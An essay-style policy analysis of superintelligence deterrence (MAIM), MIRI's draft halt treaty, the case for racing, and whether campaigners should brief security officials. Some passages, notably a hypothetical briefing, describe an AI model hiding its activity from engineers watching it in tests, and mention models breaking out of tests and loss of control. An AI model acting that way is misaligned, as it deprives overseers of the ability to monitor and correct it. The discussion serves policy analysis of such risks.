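A government can deter only what it can detect, and Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing power than they expected, largely because of better algorithms. Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, published this criticism of his own idea.

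Arnold described two ways American analysts could misjudge China's AI progress. They might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and trigger an attack. Or they might miss a new design and do nothing until China had won. More spying could make matters worse, because an agent who copies a laboratory's plans to check its progress is also stealing them.

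Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would reduce the problem. The first point is true, but it leaves out that a false alarm does far less harm when a government is only watching than when it has prepared an attack and promised to carry it out.

The threshold for attacking is also unclear. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* objected that nuclear deterrence had an obvious red line, a nuclear attack, and that MAIM has no comparable one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) added that AI will take over research gradually. A laboratory might use AI for a third of its research one year and two-thirds the next without taking any single step that would justify a strike. By the time thousands of AI systems were doing all the work, there might be very little time to respond.

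MIRI also found the plan circular. The threat of sabotage was supposed to make a rival accept inspectors, but without inspectors a government would not know when to make the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also denied that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid.

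The power grid is a weak comparison for MAIM, because under MAIM the two governments might disagree about whether the forbidden event had happened. Everyone would know if the power went out, and the only uncertainty would be how Washington would respond.

### Whether sabotage would work, or start a war

MIRI doubted that sabotage would do more than delay a determined country. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could go back to one from before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued at a slower pace.

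Delay may not deter a government that believes whoever finishes first will rule the world. Deterring it would require threatening things other than its AI, which would make the plan much more like an ordinary threat of war. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that slowing a reckless rival would be useful even if nothing stopped it, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to talk.

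RAND's researchers were more worried about escalation. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the plan soon after it appeared. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and each would watch the other so nervously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warned that if countries learned to protect their AI projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left.

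Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the country bidding for total dominance is the aggressor, and that a rival threatening its data centres is defending itself. They argued that small, early attacks would give that country a chance to back down. They also advised countries not to protect their AI projects so heavily that others would see it as preparation for a bid for power.

This disagreement depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so neither country would face a single moment of defeat. He proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each hide, disperse and defend its own. His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting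 Stability*. These measures would undo MAIM, which works only while data centres are exposed. But if AI advanced in a sudden leap, a promise not to attack might not last long once one side believed it was about to lose.

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that many American security analysts already knew the observations behind MAIM. That is only their assertion, and analysts can know an argument without accepting it. No serving official in Washington or Beijing appears to have endorsed the plan publicly. The absence of endorsements is less informative here than for the Statement on Superintelligence, because a government preparing to sabotage foreign data centres would be unlikely to announce it. But NSPM-11's call for more high-security computing centres suggests that American policy is to protect AI infrastructure rather than leave it vulnerable for the sake of stability.

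### A draft treaty to halt development

MIRI instead proposed intervening much earlier, by restricting the chips and computing power that a dangerous project would need. In November 2025, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They addressed it to governments, above all those of the United States and China, which would run the agreement through a council where each had a veto.

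The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1, a model released in January 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing AI models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored building.

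The two limits complement each other. At a realistic speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to reach the banned amount of training, so someone with a small cluster at home could do little harm with it.

Limiting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a developer would need about an eightieth as much, and inspectors would have to look for far smaller groups of chips. The draft would therefore also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. The halt could last for decades, until experts agreed that they could build superintelligence safely.

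### What intelligence agencies would have to find

Agencies would first need to locate the chips, starting before the treaty came into force. The draft bases its deadlines on how quickly someone could use a hidden cluster to break the rules.

| Chips in the cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach the banned amount of training | Deadline for monitoring | Main ways for another country to find it |
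|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, smuggling investigations |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, smuggling investigations, informants |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, smuggling investigations, informants |

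Large data centres give off a lot of heat and need their own substations and power lines, all of which satellites can detect. A government might try to disguise one as an aluminium smelter, which also uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors might have to visit smelters too. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They also estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably been smuggled into China, which makes chips harder to count because the smuggled ones would not appear in any honest buyer's records.

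Once a data centre was known, an international technical body would put inspectors, cameras and power meters there to check that its chips were only running old models. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, so inspectors could also restrict the cables. National agencies would concentrate on whatever their rival had not declared, using satellites, intercepted communications and hacking. Each country would promise not to obstruct this or conceal its sites.

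Secret research would be harder to detect than secret training. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical, so agencies could watch many of them. A few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers might still escape notice, so the draft offers asylum to informants and their families.

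An agency that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on the council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either country could therefore block an inspection on its own soil. A Chinese refusal would look suspicious, but American analysts would have to judge from outside what the site contained.

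Their judgement could lead to an attack, because the draft lets members, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb a project if they have credible evidence that it is breaking the rules, even in a country outside the treaty. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in 2023, when he wrote that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Like MAIM, the treaty relies on the threat of attack, but it bases that threat on chips and training runs, which are easier to observe than progress towards superintelligence. RAND's advice to hide and disperse AI systems would make the treaty harder to verify and would also weaken MAIM.

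The agencies would have to accept inspection themselves. Many of their computing centres have more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and the draft suggests less intrusive checks for sensitive sites but doesn't exempt them. The NSA seems unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors even on those terms. The agencies would also have to share enough evidence to persuade the other members without revealing how they got it.

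Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including that the United States would give up its technological lead, which Jay Clayton and other officials have been least willing to accept. They also write that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. No serving official appears to have adopted their proposal.

MIRI's plan for building up to the treaty starts with much smaller steps, and governments have since taken a few similar ones for their own reasons. For example, the plan recommends AI hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and Trump and Xi agreed on a similar incident channel in September 2026. There is no sign that either leader took the idea from MIRI or saw the channel as a step towards a halt.

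## Whether to take the case for restriction to security officials

People who want governments to restrict advanced AI disagree about whether to ask generals and intelligence chiefs for help. A president is unlikely to stop an important technology over the objections of the security establishment, which is a reason to seek its support. But officials who hear how powerful AI could become may decide that their own country should build it first.

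### What security officials could contribute

The best reason to involve security officials is that any agreement with China would depend on their work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres, which other countries could easily observe. Intelligence agencies run the satellites and interpret the images. Although a president could order this monitoring without first persuading the agencies to support an agreement, he would ask them beforehand whether they could detect cheating, and a doubtful answer might lead him to drop the agreement. Kennedy accepted the Joint Chiefs' conditions for the 1963 test ban because he needed their support to get the treaty through the Senate.

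Security officials also see the head of government far more often than campaigners do, but that helps campaigners only if the officials agree with them. Jay Clayton has had as good a chance as anyone to recommend a slowdown to Trump, but he rejected the idea on television.

Security officials routinely plan for unlikely disasters. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. An officer who has spent years preparing for nuclear war may find it easier to take an unprecedented threat seriously. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, appeals to this habit of planning. It lists several assumptions, including that AI could speed up AI research and that methods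 of control could lag behind, and argues that the government should prepare if even some of them are true.

However, planners usually prepare to respond to a disaster rather than to prevent one. Some players in RAND's game about escaped AI wanted AI research to continue even during the attack.

Some politicians will listen to an admiral but not to an activist, which is why the Future of Life Institute featured Mike Mullen so prominently in 2025. Opponents of a slowdown can use military credibility too. In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) relied on Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who said that the country must be as careful as possible but "cannot slow down". Anduril develops AI-driven military systems, so Brose has a commercial interest in the question.

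Campaigners once had another reason to avoid security officials, since contact might alert the officials to a technology they were ignoring. That reason has largely gone, because by late 2026 the NSA was examining frontier models and the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies. If campaigners don't talk to these officials, the officials will still hear from contractors and from people who want to race.

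### How a danger becomes a matter of survival

The fear that officials will draw the wrong conclusion has some support in political science. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described securitization, the process by which an ordinary political issue becomes a matter of survival. Someone with authority declares that something people value, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures they could not otherwise justify, such as detention without trial or a crash weapons programme.

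The number of people a threat kills does not by itself determine whether a country responds with force. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* gives the example of a coal power station whose air pollution kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb the power station, but if a missile from the same country killed five people, the neighbour might well bomb the launch site.

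Campaigners for a worldwide halt are attempting securitization themselves, because a halt would be an extraordinary measure. Officials may agree with them that survival is at stake but disagree about whose survival it is and what threatens it. The obvious response to a threat from AI to humanity is to restrain AI everywhere, but if officials instead see China's progress in AI as a threat to the United States, the obvious response is to build faster.

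The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why governments so often fail to act on threats to everyone. The abstract of his dissertation, quoted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, says the main factor is whether the great powers are in agreement or rivalry. His cases included the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s. *Against Aschenbrenner* reports that in the failures, concern for the nation prevailed over concern for humanity. Sears also found partial successes, including action on the ozone hole and biological weapons. His finding implies that winning over American officials would not be enough if their Chinese counterparts still saw AI mainly as a contest.

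American policy in 2026 mostly fits the national version. Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they turn choices that have several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of survival. It also found that the major AI companies had adopted this language when advising the government. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security.

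Later scholars pointed out that securitization can also happen through routine administration, without dramatic speeches. For example, a classified benchmark or a security clearance requirement excludes outsiders from decisions about AI. By that measure, regardless of what campaigners did, officials had turned much of American AI policy into security policy by the summer of 2026.

The theory describes such changes better than it predicts them, and it does not show that security reasoning always leads to a race. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly because nuclear weapons already protected the country. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, largely because each expected the other to answer new defences with more missiles. Both governments were acting in their own interests. The disagreement about AI is therefore partly about whether entering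 a race would serve a country's own interests.

### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

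Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find that country's submarines, tiny drones might sabotage its missiles, and cheap interceptors might stop any it launched. He expected China to compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing the methods of American laboratories.

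He took the danger of losing control seriously and saw it as another reason to race. He argued that a country would dare to stop for six months to check that its systems were safe if it was two years ahead, but not if it was two months ahead. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage within months. The United States would have to take the lead first and could then impose safety rules on everyone else, as he thought it had done with nuclear weapons.

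Another chapter, *IV. The Project*, described how the security establishment would take over. Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers working at a secure site. He argued that no company could keep out Chinese spies, and that a chief executive should not command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world.

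Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. MeriTalk reported that the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said that AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". He said the government would have to do this through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

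The idea also has supporters who accept the campaigners' main warning. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University's website, grants that superintelligence could endanger whoever builds it, but still calls on the "Free World" to both win the race and avert the danger. This is the clearest example of what opponents of engagement fear, which is that someone can take the risk of extinction seriously and still want to race.

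Brose added in 2026 that a country might never recover from falling behind. During the Cold War the United States could catch up with Soviet missiles by building more of its own, but a rival with an AI that improves itself could keep extending its lead. Orrell, in *Stop the AI Pause*, recalled that the Soviet Union had ignored the treaty against biological weapons, and warned that if one side halted alone, its existing advantages would erode.

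### Doubts about the race itself

These arguments are much weaker if China is not close, or is not trying to build superintelligence. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people misread what Beijing can do when they think a slower American pace would let China win. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

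Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race. Technology companies do much of the lobbying and gain from policies that treat their products as vital to the nation. The US government has not behaved consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its advanced H200 chips under certain conditions. However, public evidence is a weak guide to secret Chinese plans, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it believes the Americans already are.

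Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* with later events and found them stronger on computing and energy than on politics. For example, the government loosened export controls, which was not the response Aschenbrenner had expected. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* found his premises about AI's progress and military importance plausible but disputed that they must lead to a government takeover. At the end of 2026 the government was testing and buying companies' models and the laboratories were still separate, though Aschenbrenner's deadline for a takeover has not passed.

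His plan for a safe lead also leaves several steps unexplained. Rendall and colleagues point out that China would have to let the United States finish its superintelligence without attacking. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. After winning the race, the American government would also have to want strict safety rules, although the current one has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be under control.

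### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who favor racing to build superintelligence, but argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Its abilities would have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. People who favor racing also assume that governments understand all this and act rationally to survive.

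If so, China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argued. China might not attack if it did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to work in secret, although the size of the project would probably give it away. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would mean the race was close and nobody had time for safety.

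As long as Chinese agents can steal the AI research, the American lead will keep disappearing, but stopping them would give China more reason to use force.

If AI capabilities leap suddenly, developers are also more likely to lose control. Control methods that work on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones. If they lost control of a system that could defeat China's armed forces, it could also defeat America's.

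Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could end American democracy, because the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. Aschenbrenner feared that company executives could take power this way, and trusted the government's chain of command to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman doubt that existing checks would survive such a concentration of power, particularly if officials had built the system quickly and in secret.

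Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma". Each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, and races only because it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with invented scores, where a higher score is better for the country making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
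| Country races | 2 | 1 |

With these scores, holding back can be the better choice even if a country has little trust in its rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. Verification could therefore be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

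The result depends heavily on the scores, however, and a security official might choose different ones.

| Scores | Chance that the rival holds back at which restraint becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| As Katzke and Futerman set them | Above 11 per cent |
| Being left behind scores −10 instead of 0 | Above 58 per cent |
| Winning alone scores 12 instead of 2 | None, because racing is always better |

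The last set of scores turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks the winner would control its superintelligence and enjoy lasting safety will score winning alone very highly. Katzke and Futerman reply that a winner would first have to get through the dangers of war, loss of control and dictatorship. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

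Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States has no reason to race if China hasn't understood the importance of superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner expected China to understand it later, and an official could still want to build up a lead before then. Verification, in which Katzke and Futerman are confident, may also become harder. They concede that better methods could shrink the necessary data centres or let developers spread the work among many sites. Rendall and colleagues think that in the long run people could probably build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

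Many officials may reject the shared assumption. An official who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, has no reason to fear a single moment of defeat. Katzke and Futerman reported in 2024 that the dominant view in Washington favoured a general technological lead over China, which did not require a race to superintelligence. An official who holds this view would probably want neither a Manhattan Project nor a halt.

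### One briefing, followed to a race and to a halt

Suppose an AI company shows the Director of National Intelligence an unreleased model that can do nearly all the work of designing its own successor. In tests, the model hid some of its activity from the engineers watching it. The company thinks the successor could be superintelligent. The director reports this to the president.

Katzke and Futerman give hypothetical estimates that the president's advisers might use: a 10 per cent chance that the United States would lose control of its superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if the United States did not. They count a Chinese superintelligence as a disaster for the United States whether or not China controlled it. On these figures, a government that cared only about national survival would build a superintelligence.

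The advisers therefore recommend a race. The engineers move to a secure site and the government classifies the test results, so few outside scientists learn that the model hid its activity. Chinese analysts notice that well-known researchers have stopped publishing and that a vast data centre is being built. They warn their leaders, who order their own project. The Americans acted on an estimated 20 per cent chance of a Chinese superintelligence, and doing so has helped raise that chance well above 20 per cent.

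The same briefing can lead to a halt if the advisers change one of their beliefs.

| Belief | Chance of disaster if the United States goes ahead | Chance of disaster if it stops | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | Go ahead |
| The hidden activity means that control is less likely than they thought | 30 per cent | 20 per cent | Stop |
| An agreement and close surveillance would probably keep China from building one | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | Stop |
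| China would have a 15 per cent chance of stealing or copying a successful American system | 23.5 per cent | 20 per cent | Stop |

The last row adds a danger that the original estimates left out, which is that China could get the system even if the Americans finish first. It has a 15 per cent chance of doing so in the 90 per cent of cases where the Americans keep control, which adds 13.5 percentage points to the risk.

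The advisers might also decide that Chinese domination would be terrible but less bad than human extinction. Suppose they count domination as a quarter as bad as losing control, and think China would be just as likely to lose control as the United States. Stopping is then as bad as a 6.5 per cent chance of losing control, compared with 10 per cent for going ahead.

In these versions the president asks the company to stop work on the successor and proposes talks with Beijing. The intelligence agencies start looking for a Chinese project. The halt may not last, because a suspicious new data centre could raise the estimated chance of Chinese cheating from 5 to 15 per cent and make going ahead look safer again.

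The advisers are convinced in every version that the successor would be powerful, and none of these changes concerns its power. A more impressive demonstration would therefore not persuade them to support a halt, and it might make them more anxious to own the system. An official who accepts only that superintelligence would be powerful may be more dangerous than one who has never thought about it. Campaigners who brief security officials would do better to concentrate on evidence about control, theft and verification.

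### What the institutions might do with the warning

Officials may also treat a warning about loss of control as a warning about hackers and terrorists, which are easier for them to deal with. But some take loss of control seriously, including the head of MI5 and many respondents to the 2026 survey. Concern about misuse can also lead to real restrictions, as the NSA's reported request about cryptography suggests.

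Secrecy is a more serious objection. Rendall and colleagues think a race would encourage secrecy and make robust public debate about the risks harder. In *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project is wary of the growing links between AI developers, security agencies and competition with China. It points out that Anthropic revived talk of a pause two days after Trump ordered the classified benchmark. A company that helps design secret tests could gain influence over rules that its competitors never see.

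Campaigners can reduce the problem of secrecy by giving officials only what they would also publish, but they can't stop officials from classifying their own findings. Some secrecy is reasonable, but outside scientists need to see evidence about whether developers can control their models, because those scientists are the most likely to find a mistake in it.

The armed forces also have reasons to want more AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of arms races and existential risk has helped to speed up military adoption and lower safety standards, which its subtitle calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which favours speed, is good evidence for this view. Supporters of engagement can reply that military users suffer directly when a system fails, and that Melvin Laird helped to close a weapons programme in his own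 department. But Laird saw little use for those weapons, and few defence secretaries will think the same of AI.

Emergency powers may outlast the emergency. The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, dates from the Korean War. Lawfare published a warning that leaders who believe the race for superintelligence is existential, and will be over in a few years, could justify almost anything to win it. The article cited the anti-communist "red scares" of the last century, which destroyed lives and livelihoods.

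A halt would require emergency powers too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let officials monitor computer chips and researchers, possibly for decades. In *Existential security* (2023), a response to Sears's work, Hobson and Corry asked whether security in humanity's name would safeguard people or spread power around the world. Legislators could make the powers expire unless renewed, and give courts and a civilian inspector the right to examine how officials used them. These limits would help, but a threat that never clearly ends gives legislators a reason to keep renewing the powers.

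Security arguments for a slowdown can also alienate China, whose agreement matters most. Assuring the Pentagon that the United States will stay ahead is likely to alarm Beijing. Qi (2026), in the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. State media have their own reasons for saying so, but Dario Amodei did combine his proposal with tighter chip controls, and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge.

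### Asking for less than a halt

Campaigners could limit themselves to requests that officials can accept without taking a view on a pause. Preventing the theft of models is the easiest to propose, because supporters of a race also want it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is even partly true, an American pause could fail because China could copy the best model and continue from there. However, the report places better security on a path that runs "up to and including" a Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner also used theft to justify a government takeover. Campaigners who want only better security would need to say so clearly, and to ask that outside safety researchers keep their access.

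Incident reporting fits their purpose better. Reports of models that hide their activity or break out of tests would give officials evidence about control, and that evidence could change the decision in the worked example. The reports would still be useful if no halt came. The Super Intelligence Force is already setting up such a system under Emil Michael, and the main open question is who sees the reports. If a civilian body such as CAISI received copies and published what it safely could, the evidence would not depend on the judgement of one Pentagon official.

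Agencies could also study verification without promising to support an agreement. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to threaten a country's security. AI makes this problem worse when the same data centre trains new models and runs military ones. Katzke and Futerman suggest separating the two uses, so that inspectors could visit training sites without learning about military systems. Generals could make that change at modest cost while still opposing a treaty, and it would give a later president an option that does not exist now.

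Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing ways to keep AI under control, even with China. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But a method that makes AI more obedient could also make it more useful to an army, so officials would have to choose carefully what to share.

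Other campaigners prefer to start with legislators, as ControlAI has done in Britain. In the United States, only Congress could give a civilian regulator clear power to stop a model's training, and it can question officials in public. Members of its intelligence committees can also hear secret evidence, so this route can still draw on what the agencies know. Security officials would still be consulted, since a senator considering a halt would probably ask Clayton or the Joint Chiefs how it would affect the country's defences. But they would be answering a specific proposal whose terms Congress had already debated, and other witnesses could challenge their answers.
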